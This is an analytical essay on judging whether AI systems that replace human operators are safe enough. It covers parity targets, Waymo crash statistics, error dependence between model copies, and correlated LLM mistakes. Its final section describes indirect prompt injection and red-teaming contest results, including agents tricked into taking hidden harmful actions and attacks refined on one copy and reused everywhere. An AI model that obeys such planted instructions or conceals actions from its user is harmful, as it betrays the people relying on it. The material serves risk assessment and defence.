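Safety engineers already use this principle. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call it "Globally At Least Equivalent" in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, and suggest it as one way to decide whether the risk from a machine learning system is acceptable. The system can be compared with human performance or with a system that doesn't use AI. A similar rule lets railway developers compare a new train with an existing one.

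### The cost of waiting

More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimates how many more people would die if regulators held automated cars to a stricter standard than parity with human drivers. Its model, built at the research institute RAND, compares allowing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

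They ran the model for 500 possible futures, which differed in how quickly people switched to the cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much people drove and whether ordinary cars became safer. Early introduction saved more lives in most of these futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

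RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the futures in detail:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
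| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, but the initial 10% safety improvement accounts for very few of them. If the cars drove 1% of all miles in their first year, a 10% improvement would prevent about 37 of the 37,000 deaths. If they later drove half of all miles and were 90% safer, they would prevent more than 16,000 a year. Early introduction helps mainly because people start switching sooner and the cars learn from the extra miles. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect by 2035 with test drivers and simulation alone, the case for selling them in 2020 would be weaker, although a late start would still delay the switch.

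The same arithmetic could justify cars that are slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Cars 10% more dangerous than the average driver would cause about 37 extra deaths in that first year and might still save hundreds of thousands of lives later. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to raising the risk for today's road users in the hope that the technology will mature. A parity target rules out such an increase, at least for road users as a whole.

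Kalra herself thinks regulators should require the cars to do more than beat the average driver, because a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. She thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between that and near perfection. Her spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the study.

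How far the argument applies to a control room depends on how much harm the operators' errors do now. Suppose that errors at a plant kill one person every 20 years. If the owners wait 20 years to install a system that would prevent 90% of those deaths, the delay will lead to an expected 0.9 deaths. That is still a loss, but a much smaller one than on the roads, and the owners may reasonably spend some of the time on testing.

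### Which human?

Most versions of the argument use the average driver as the benchmark, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers have one crash per million miles, and impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often. The average is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles. A machine that matched this average would crash 45% more often than careful drivers.

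If the machine replaced every driver in the example, the total number of crashes would stay the same. There would be more crashes if it mostly replaced careful drivers and fewer if it mostly took drunk people home. The average is therefore the right reference only when the machine takes over a representative share of the driving.

The standard of a careful and competent driver is closer to the one courts already use. Koopman and Widen explain that under US law, a person is negligent if they take less care than someone of ordinary prudence would have in the same circumstances. They propose holding automated vehicles to this standard too, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach.

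Matching the best human is harder to justify as a minimum. No railway or power plant can staff every shift with its best operator, so people have always accepted a higher risk than that. Matching the best operator could still be a sensible aim for a developer, since software can repeat its best performance without getting tired.

Trained operators probably vary less than the driving public, because employers select, license and supervise them. But the choice between the average and the typical operator as the benchmark can still matter. If nine operators each have an HEP of 0.0005 and a tenth has an HEP of 0.0055, their average is 0.001. A machine that matched that average would err twice as often as nine of the ten people it replaced.

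The human in the comparison should also have the same equipment as the AI. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars whose fatality rate is 10% below that of ordinary traffic entirely because they have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same car would be safer than the software. They call this a "risk subsidy", because the gain from one feature hides the harm from another. They also cite an analysis of a driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with it switched on.

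The same thing could happen in a control room. Suppose a plant replaces its misleading displays and also replaces its operators with an AI system, and the probability of a wrong diagnosis falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The AI system looks five times as reliable as the operators. But the SPAR-H HEP for diagnosis by operators in ordinary conditions is 0.01, so with the new displays they might have made only a tenth as many errors as the system.

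European policy on automated driving started from parity with human drivers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that regulators could justify licensing automated vehicles only if the vehicles were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen call this a "positive risk balance" and say the German car industry in particular has used it as a guide.

In 2022, the UK's Law Commission proposed two routes to authorization. One was approval under the international standards of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The other required "at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection", a phrase that does not mention a human driver. The commission also recommended against moving risk onto vulnerable groups.

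### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published a series of peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The later *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

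Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles. The crash counts in the table below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals, added here, account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
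| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |

These reductions are too large to be chance, so the main question is whether the human benchmark is fair. Waymo's researchers build it in several steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways.
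2. They count the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes themselves. Two human drivers who hit each other count twice, because each of them has had a crash. Counting crashes would make human drivers look much safer than they are: the US had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.
3. They raise the injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
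4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

The third step helps Waymo, but not enough to explain the result. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

Location matters more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A system with three injury crashes per million miles would have 55% fewer than human drivers in San Francisco and 54% more than those in Phoenix. A national average would therefore be a poor standard for a service that operates in only a few cities.

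The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. It also includes impaired drivers and older cars. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver to test how well its software avoids collisions. But nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive, so the company cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

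Judging by insurance claims, newer equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Those figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall.

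Independent evidence also comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose researchers examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough that an ordinary driver would have told the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a 4% higher rate in Austin, where the sample was small.

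Waymo's cars also drive more slowly than most traffic. Half of their crashes were on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Low speeds make crashes less severe, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from the choice of roads.

The evidence covers one company's cars, on the streets where they operate, with remote staff available to advise them in unusual situations. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not have to publish their mileage. The result does not support general conclusions about AI drivers, let alone about AI systems in control rooms.

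### Deaths are too rare to compare early

Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Koopman and Widen think this is a basic weakness of any standard that relies on total deaths. About one person dies per 74 million miles driven in the US, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming only one to three million miles each. Regulators would have to decide whether to allow the cars long before anyone could measure their death rate.

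Waymo's 271 million miles are still too few to establish whether its fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have about 3.7 deaths over that distance. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 12% chance of one death or none, so a single death would not be enough to show that Waymo is safer.

The distance needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars really are. The table gives the approximate mileage for an 80% chance of showing an improvement on the national rate, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

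| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 470 million |
| 50% | 1.4 billion |
| 10% | More than 40 billion |

This is a serious problem for a rule that allows cars when they are 10% safer. More than 40 billion miles is over 1% of the miles driven in the US each year, so the cars would already have to be in wide use before anyone could use death counts to confirm that they met the standard. RAND's researchers recognized that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

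Less severe crashes are more common than fatal ones, so they allow an earlier comparison. Waymo's cars had three crashes involving serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. Their fatal crash rate would match the human rate only if their serious crashes were about 19 times as likely as human drivers' to kill someone, which seems unlikely on the evidence so far.

Koopman and Widen accept that injury data will come sooner, but question how well that data predicts deaths. One faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it, and a power cut that darkened traffic signals could affect hundreds of cars at once. A good record cannot rule out such events. Most of Waymo's analyses also combine all its software versions, because splitting the mileage would leave too little data on each. The overall figures are therefore better evidence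 of the fleet's past safety than of the latest version's.

### Who bears the remaining risk?

Total deaths can fall while some people become less safe. Koopman and Widen give the deliberately extreme example of automated cars that halve road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that saved 1,000 occupants but killed 100 more pedestrians. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk.

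Waymo's results are reassuring about the groups that crash records identify. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. But the published figures do not show whether the cars are safer for children, wheelchair users or road workers, some of the groups Koopman and Widen worry about.

A regulator could require parity for each group separately. This would deal with the objection in principle, but it needs much more data. If a group suffers only one crash in 100, the fleet has to drive about 100 times as far to collect as many cases for that group as for the whole population. With 20 groups, a system that was exactly as safe as people for all of them would probably appear significantly worse for at least one by chance. For small groups, staged tests would be more useful than waiting for crashes.

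Similar shifts could happen in a plant. An AI system might halve the total number of errors and still double the number of times someone opens a steam line while maintenance staff are working on it. A single HEP for the whole job would show only the improvement.

Judging crashes by legal fault can also hide risk. If a robotaxi often brakes for no obvious reason, the drivers who hit it from behind will usually get the blame, even if the robotaxi has twice as many such crashes as a person would. Koopman and Widen therefore want automated vehicles to do better than people both in the crashes they cause and in all crashes. Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of fault. Its cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers. That reduction is much smaller than the 96% at intersections.

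### Why people ask for more than parity

Many people want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey by Liu and colleagues in which respondents would tolerate automated cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would find the risk broadly acceptable only if the cars were 100 times as safe.

Four times as safe means 75% less harm, the same as one of the stricter policies in RAND's model. A hundred times as safe means 99% less harm, which is stricter than any of them. If the model is right, requiring the margin people ask for would result in many more deaths. Waymo's cars have about one-sixth as many injury crashes as the human benchmark, which is within the range people in the survey would tolerate but far short of the level they would broadly accept.

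People may react to the kind of mistake as well as the number of mistakes. Koopman and Widen expect little sympathy for a car that runs a red light and kills someone, even if the fleet has halved total deaths. Courts would not excuse a human driver for a good record or for having saved lives either.

That is a good reason to hold manufacturers responsible for negligent driving, but a weaker reason to keep a safer system off the road. A regulator can allow the fleet because it reduces deaths, and a court can still make the manufacturer pay for a crash that a careful driver would have avoided. Koopman and Widen themselves regard parity as necessary but not sufficient, and would add requirements on negligent driving, risk to particular groups, industry safety standards, regulation and ethics.

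A margin can also make sense for people who think only about their own safety. As in the earlier example, a careful driver who switches to a car that matches the average may take on more risk. Uncertainty about the measurements is another reason to ask for more than parity. But neither reason explains a factor of 100. In the example, a car would need to be only about 1.45 times as safe as the average to match the careful drivers.

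Public opinion still affects how many lives the technology can save. In RAND's scenarios, early introduction would save 1.1 million lives and late introduction 580,000. Suppose early introduction also risked a backlash that ended the technology before it saved anyone. Early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of that backlash was above 47%. If waiting also risked a backlash, the limit would be higher.

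Proving a larger margin also takes more testing. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a developer would need about 300,000 error-free trials to show that a system is 100 times as reliable as operators with an HEP of 0.001.

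## What changes when copies of one model replace many operators?

An AI system can have the same error rate as the operator it replaces and still make a plant less safe if another copy of the system checks its work. In the example below, an operator makes an error and a human checker misses it about 1.6 times in 10,000. If two AI copies with the same individual error rate repeat each other's mistakes, an error gets past both 30 times in 10,000.

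An HEP describes one person doing one task, so it cannot reveal this difference. Analysts account for it separately, through dependence.

### Five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann divided dependence into five levels, each with an equation for the probability of a second failure once the first has happened. Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* sets out the equations and gives examples like those below. N is the probability of the second failure on its own.

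| Dependence | Probability of the second failure | If N = 0.003 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.003 | An operator scans two displays at well-separated times |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.053 | A supervisor checks an operator in a newly formed crew |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | A supervisor and operators work together in normal conditions |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.50 | An operator checks the supervisor's work |
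| Complete | 1 | 1 | An operator skips a step that the next step relies on |

Each of the five equations moves the probability from N towards 1 by a fixed fraction of the distance: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. Low dependence is therefore like a checker who automatically repeats the operator's failure one time in 20 and otherwise works independently.

Swain and Guttmann chose these shares by judgement. They considered a quarter, a half and three-quarters for the middle levels, but thought these values would make the jump from zero to low dependence much too large. They called their final values interim. Yang and Park are among those now trying to improve on them, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

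The analyst chooses a level of dependence by considering how close together the tasks are in time and place, whether they serve the same function, and how similar the people are in training, status and responsibility. Two copies of a model have the same training, which suggests a high level of dependence.

Swain and Guttmann's example of a tax return shows why the kind of error matters too. Someone who adds a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same order is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding the column in the other direction lowers it, and waiting a day makes the attempts practically independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way the next day.

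Language models make mostly chance slips in the Tower of Hanoi test but repeated mistakes on the hard steps of Checkers Jumping.

### An operator and a checker

Suppose an operator has an HEP of 0.003 for setting a valve, and a checker has an HEP of 0.003 for overlooking a wrong setting. The probability that both fail depends heavily on the level of dependence:

| Dependence | Calculation | Both fail, per 10,000 attempts |
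|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.003 × 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Low | 0.003 × 0.053 | 1.6 |
| Moderate | 0.003 × 0.145 | 4.4 |
| High | 0.003 × 0.50 | 15 |
| Complete | 0.003 × 1 | 30 |

Swain and Guttmann thought that the result for zero dependence was unbelievably low for most human actions and that low dependence was usually a reasonable assumption.

If two copies of a model with an error rate of 0.003 replace both people, and the checking copy always repeats the other's mistake, both copies fail three times in 1,000, about 19 times as often as the two people. Yet each copy, tested alone, would meet the parity target exactly. For the pair to fail as rarely as the two people, each copy would need an error rate of about 0.00016.

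Copies may not always repeat a mistake, since a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The result depends on how the model's errors are spread across the situations it meets. If e is the error rate in a particular situation and the copies answer separately, then over all situations:

probability that both fail = (mean of e)² + variance of e

The three models below all have an average error rate of 0.003:

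| Where the model errs | Both copies fail, per 10,000 attempts | Chance that the second copy fails if the first does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% of the time in every situation | 0.09 | 0.3% |
| 30% of the time in 1% of situations, never elsewhere | 9 | 30% |
| Always in 0.3% of situations, never elsewhere | 30 | 100% |

A developer can find out which level of dependence applies by running two copies on the same cases and counting how often both fail. At an error rate of 0.003, one copy would make 100 errors in about 33,000 cases. The other copy would repeat about five of them at low dependence and about 15 at moderate dependence.

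Inconsistency like that seen in the airline tests is a drawback in a single agent, but it gives a second copy some chance of getting right what the first got wrong.

### A thousand operators or a thousand copies

The same problem can affect many plants at once. For example, a storm might set off the same unusual alarm at 1,000 plants. The plants might all have human operators, each with an HEP of 0.001 for the response, or all have copies of one model with an error rate of 0.001. The table assumes that the operators are independent and that all the copies respond in the same way.

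| | Independent operators | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no errors | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more errors | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 errors | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

If each error does the same damage whatever happens elsewhere, the expected damage is the same for the copies as for the operators. The copies are also more likely to get through the storm without any errors. But if the plants supply an electricity grid that collapses only if it loses ten or more of them, the copies are about 10,000 times as likely as the operators to cause a blackout.

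Human operators are not fully independent, because they share procedures and training. One crew may also run several reactors. Hamza describes a plan by the reactor company NuScale for three operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, where a misunderstanding could affect every reactor. A widely used model could create the same kind of dependence across thousands of sites.

Copies fail together only if they meet the same difficulty at the same time. On an ordinary day, different plants face different situations, and the copies' errors would be scattered much like the operators'. A storm, a faulty software update, or an attacker who reuses a successful attack at every site could make many copies fail at once.

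Identical copies are also easier to correct. If a certain situation arose once a year at each of the 1,000 plants, at random times, and the model always got it wrong, there would be 1,000 errors a year. A developer who noticed the first error and corrected every copy within a week would limit the total to about 20. Retraining 1,000 operators would probably take longer. The advantage disappears if nobody recognizes the first error, or if the situation arises everywhere at once.

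### How often do different models make the same mistake?

A plant could use a different company's model as the checker. This would help most if the two models made different mistakes, but studies from 2025 and 2026 found that such models often make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

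| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose at random among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The study's regression for HELM implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared errors, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%.

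This affects checking directly. Kim and colleagues also had some models judge the answers of others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests voting among different models. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would have been right about 98% of the time.

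At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on 1.6%. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, and in about 17% of those cases the other 14 were all wrong too. If those 14 had each been wrong half the time, independently of one another, they would all have been wrong in about one case in 16,000.

A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. The models tended to repeat their shared wrong answers, so asking again would often not have exposed the error. But the sample was small, and some of the results were not statistically significant.

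None of these percentages can be used directly in THERP's equations. The 60% on HELM is the chance that two models agree when both are wrong, whereas THERP's equations use the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by measuring how often both models give the same wrong answer, among pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong. For two systems that each have an error rate of 0.003 and always agree when both are wrong, this measure would be about 2.7% under low dependence and 100% under complete dependence.

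Random choice is also a weak comparison. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, so two people who are both wrong may also agree more often than they would by chance. Mistakes in the answer key can add false agreement, because good models will give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. These are mostly exam questions, which models get wrong far more often than once in 1,000 attempts. The studies are good evidence against assuming independence, but they do not provide a dependence level for routine work in a plant.

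### Why analysts set floors under joint probabilities

Human reliability analysts face a similar problem when one crew has several chances to prevent an accident. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) lists seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The probability that operators fail to recognize or decide on an action ranges from 0.00014 to 0.027. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives about three in a billion billion, which is far too low to believe.

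A distracted crew could miss all seven actions for the same reason. Thornsbury and colleagues therefore add one event to the fault tree that makes all seven fail together. They recommend a probability of 0.0005 for this kind of distraction when the crew has less than an hour, and 0.00005 when it has longer, since extra staff may arrive and notice what the crew has missed. They cite a fire at the Robinson nuclear plant as an example of a crew overlooking seal cooling.

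Analysts also set a minimum value, or floor, for the joint probability of several human errors. In *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) trace the practice to NRC guidance, which suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in an accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001 without a justification. The guidance gives the example of a heart attack, which the usual methods leave out but which could disrupt every later action. A floor also keeps a sequence in the risk model when its calculated probability would otherwise be too small to include.

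Presley and colleagues object to applying the same floor on joint error probability everywhere. It can give a plant with five chances to recover the same joint probability as a plant with two, and it provides no guidance on how to improve either. It can also count the same cause twice. If a single heart attack would defeat two combinations of actions, adding a floor of 0.00001 for each gives a total of 0.00002 for that one event. The NRC's newer dependency model instead has analysts identify which kinds of mistake an earlier failure makes more likely.

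A floor of 0.00001 could be much too low for copies of an AI model. Three copies with error rates of 0.001 would all fail together once in a billion attempts if their errors were independent, but once in 1,000 if they always made the same mistakes. A cautious regulator could start from the error rate of a single copy and accept a lower joint probability only as far as tests of the copies on the same cases support it.

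### A person and an AI system

Dependence can also favour AI, because a person and an AI system that make different mistakes may work better together than two people or two copies of one model. Radpour (2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. A language model does not get tired at night or stop noticing a hazard after months of routine work, so it may catch what a person overlooks.

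In Radpour's main example, a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI assistant misses 30%. Radpour multiplies these figures to estimate that both miss only 6%. The percentages are illustrative, and the multiplication assumes independence without measuring it. THERP's equations show how much the answer depends on that assumption:

| Dependence | AI misses a hazard that the person missed | Both miss it |
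|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 6% |
| Low | 34% | 7% |
| Moderate | 40% | 8% |
| High | 65% | 13% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% |

The pair still does better than the researcher alone at every level except complete dependence, so Radpour's conclusion holds even with a fair amount of correlation. But the estimate is robust only because the miss rates are high. Moving from zero to moderate dependence raises the joint probability of failure by a third here, but raised it almost fiftyfold for the operator and checker with HEPs of 0.003.

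An AI checker could be useful in a plant even if it errs much more often than a human checker. Suppose it overlooks 5% of wrong valve settings, 17 times the human checker's rate. If its errors are independent of the operator's, the pair fails on 0.003 × 0.05 = 0.00015 of attempts, about as often as two people with low dependence. If the AI checker also has low dependence on the operator, the pair fails on about 0.0003 of attempts, nearly twice as often as the two people.

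Whether a person's errors and a model's errors are independent depends on their cause. Tiredness affects only the person, but a misleading display, such as the valve light at Three Mile Island, could mislead both. So could a mistake in a procedure that both follow.

The person may also start to rely on the AI system. Radpour regards this as the most dangerous case, because a person who accepts the system's wrong answers uncritically makes the same errors it does. Relying on the system to notice hazards can also do harm. In the laboratory example, if the errors stayed independent, the pair would do worse than the researcher alone only if the researcher's miss rate rose from 20% to more than two-thirds. With moderate dependence, the threshold would be half.

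Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is better evidence than multiplying error rates, because it measures the combined performance of doctors and the system, including any effect the system had on how carefully the doctors worked.

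## Do human error probabilities hold when someone is trying to cause the error?

Human error probabilities (HEPs) do not hold when someone is trying to cause the error. They describe how often people err across the situations a job normally brings, but an attacker can choose the situations in which people or machines fail most. At one hospital group, nearly a third of staff clicked a link in a fake email about holidays. In public contests reported in 2025 and 2026, attackers got every AI model tested to do something harmful.

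An AI system that matches an operator's HEP could therefore be much easier to deceive than the operator, or much harder.

### What the methods leave out

Swain and Guttmann left out malevolent behaviour because they did not consider it error. A saboteur on the staff does what he means to do. But if a caller posing as a manager persuades an honest operator to close the wrong valve, the operator has made an error by Swain and Guttmann's definition, because he was trying to do the job and acted outside the system's limits.

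The tables in Swain and Guttmann's handbook are a poor guide to how often people would err when someone is trying to cause the error. The values describe ordinary work, and Swain and Guttmann list plant security among the subjects they had not studied. The ATO-Risk project on driverless trains also left cybersecurity out of its scope.

HEPs leave out sabotage, which makes operators look safer than they are. Replacing an operator with an AI system removes the risk of sabotage by that operator, but a comparison of HEPs doesn't count this benefit. Leaving out deception could favour either the operator or the system, depending on which is easier to deceive.

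Swain and Guttmann thought that most errors in a well-organized plant come from the work situation, such as neighbouring controls with similar labels, and relatively few from the person's character. An attacker can create such a situation on purpose. Analysts using the NRC's ATHEANA method (NRC, 2000) search for an "error-forcing context", meaning conditions that make an error likely. An attacker looks for much the same conditions, but to cause errors rather than prevent them.

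The effect on an HEP can be very large. In SPAR-H, the HEP for diagnosis is 0.01 in ordinary conditions and 0.5 with misleading displays. Suppose the displays mislead the operator by accident once in 10,000 diagnoses. The average HEP is then:

0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.01005

Misleading displays are so rare that they hardly affect the average human error probability (HEP). An attacker who can falsify the display makes it misleading every time, which raises the same operator's HEP to 0.5.

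An attacker can also choose when to cause the error. In the earlier gauge example, a misreading did harm only if the pressure was dangerously high, which was true of one hour in a thousand, and someone who wants to cause an accident will wait for such an hour.

### What happens after a thousand attempts?

If each attempt to deceive an operator has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

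1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Practically 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Practically 100% |

An operator with a 0.001 probability of error at each of 1,000 ordinary opportunities has a 63% chance of making at least one error. But most ordinary errors do no harm or get caught by a colleague, while an attacker tries only for harmful errors and may need just one to succeed.

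Attempts are rarely independent. A target that recognizes one version of a trick will probably recognize the next, so repeating the trick helps the attacker less than the table indicates. But once a trick has worked, the attacker can use it again elsewhere.

Suppose an attacker wants to mislead the operators of 1,000 plants, and an untested message has a 0.001 chance of fooling an operator, whether human or AI. If each plant has its own human operator, the attacker can expect one success from sending a message to each. If all the plants use copies of one AI model, the attacker can try different messages on a single copy until one works, which takes 1,000 attempts on average, and then send that message to every plant. If it works half the time on the other copies, it will fool about 500 of them.

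### AI systems under attack

Most of the evidence concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent may follow these instructions as if they came from its user. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might follow a hidden instruction to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read.

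*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest organized by the security firm Gray Swan, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules, for instance by showing a user another patient's medical records. About 62,000 of the attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every type of scenario. When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks, most agents broke the rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

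*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a stricter test. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave its user a final answer with no sign of it. Such failures are worse because the user is unlikely to notice and correct them. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, failing on 8.5% of the attempts against it, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, failing on 0.5%. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

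Attackers in this contest could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as upper bounds for attacks that get only one exchange with the agent. But the rates also depend on the attackers' skill. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of all attempts in the contest, and on 2.5% of selected attacks that had already worked on at least one model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack in another Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times the model's failure rate across all contest attempts.

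The next table shows how failure rates rise with the number of attempts. The right-hand column, added here, shows what the formula above predicts from the first attempt.

| Model and test | First attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Practically 100% |
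| GPT-5.6 Sol, selected attacks | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, selected attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, selected attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The first row comes from The Decoder and the second from VentureBeat. The last three come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and only those three models took the same test. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some.

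The failure rates rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent, probably because a model is much weaker in some scenarios than in others. Anthropic's coding test supports this. Attacking software made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance, the software would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13.

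In a similar test, Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface in 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of attacks succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where the model's failure rate was therefore about 7.5%. An attacker who can find that scenario would face the 7.5% rate rather than the average.

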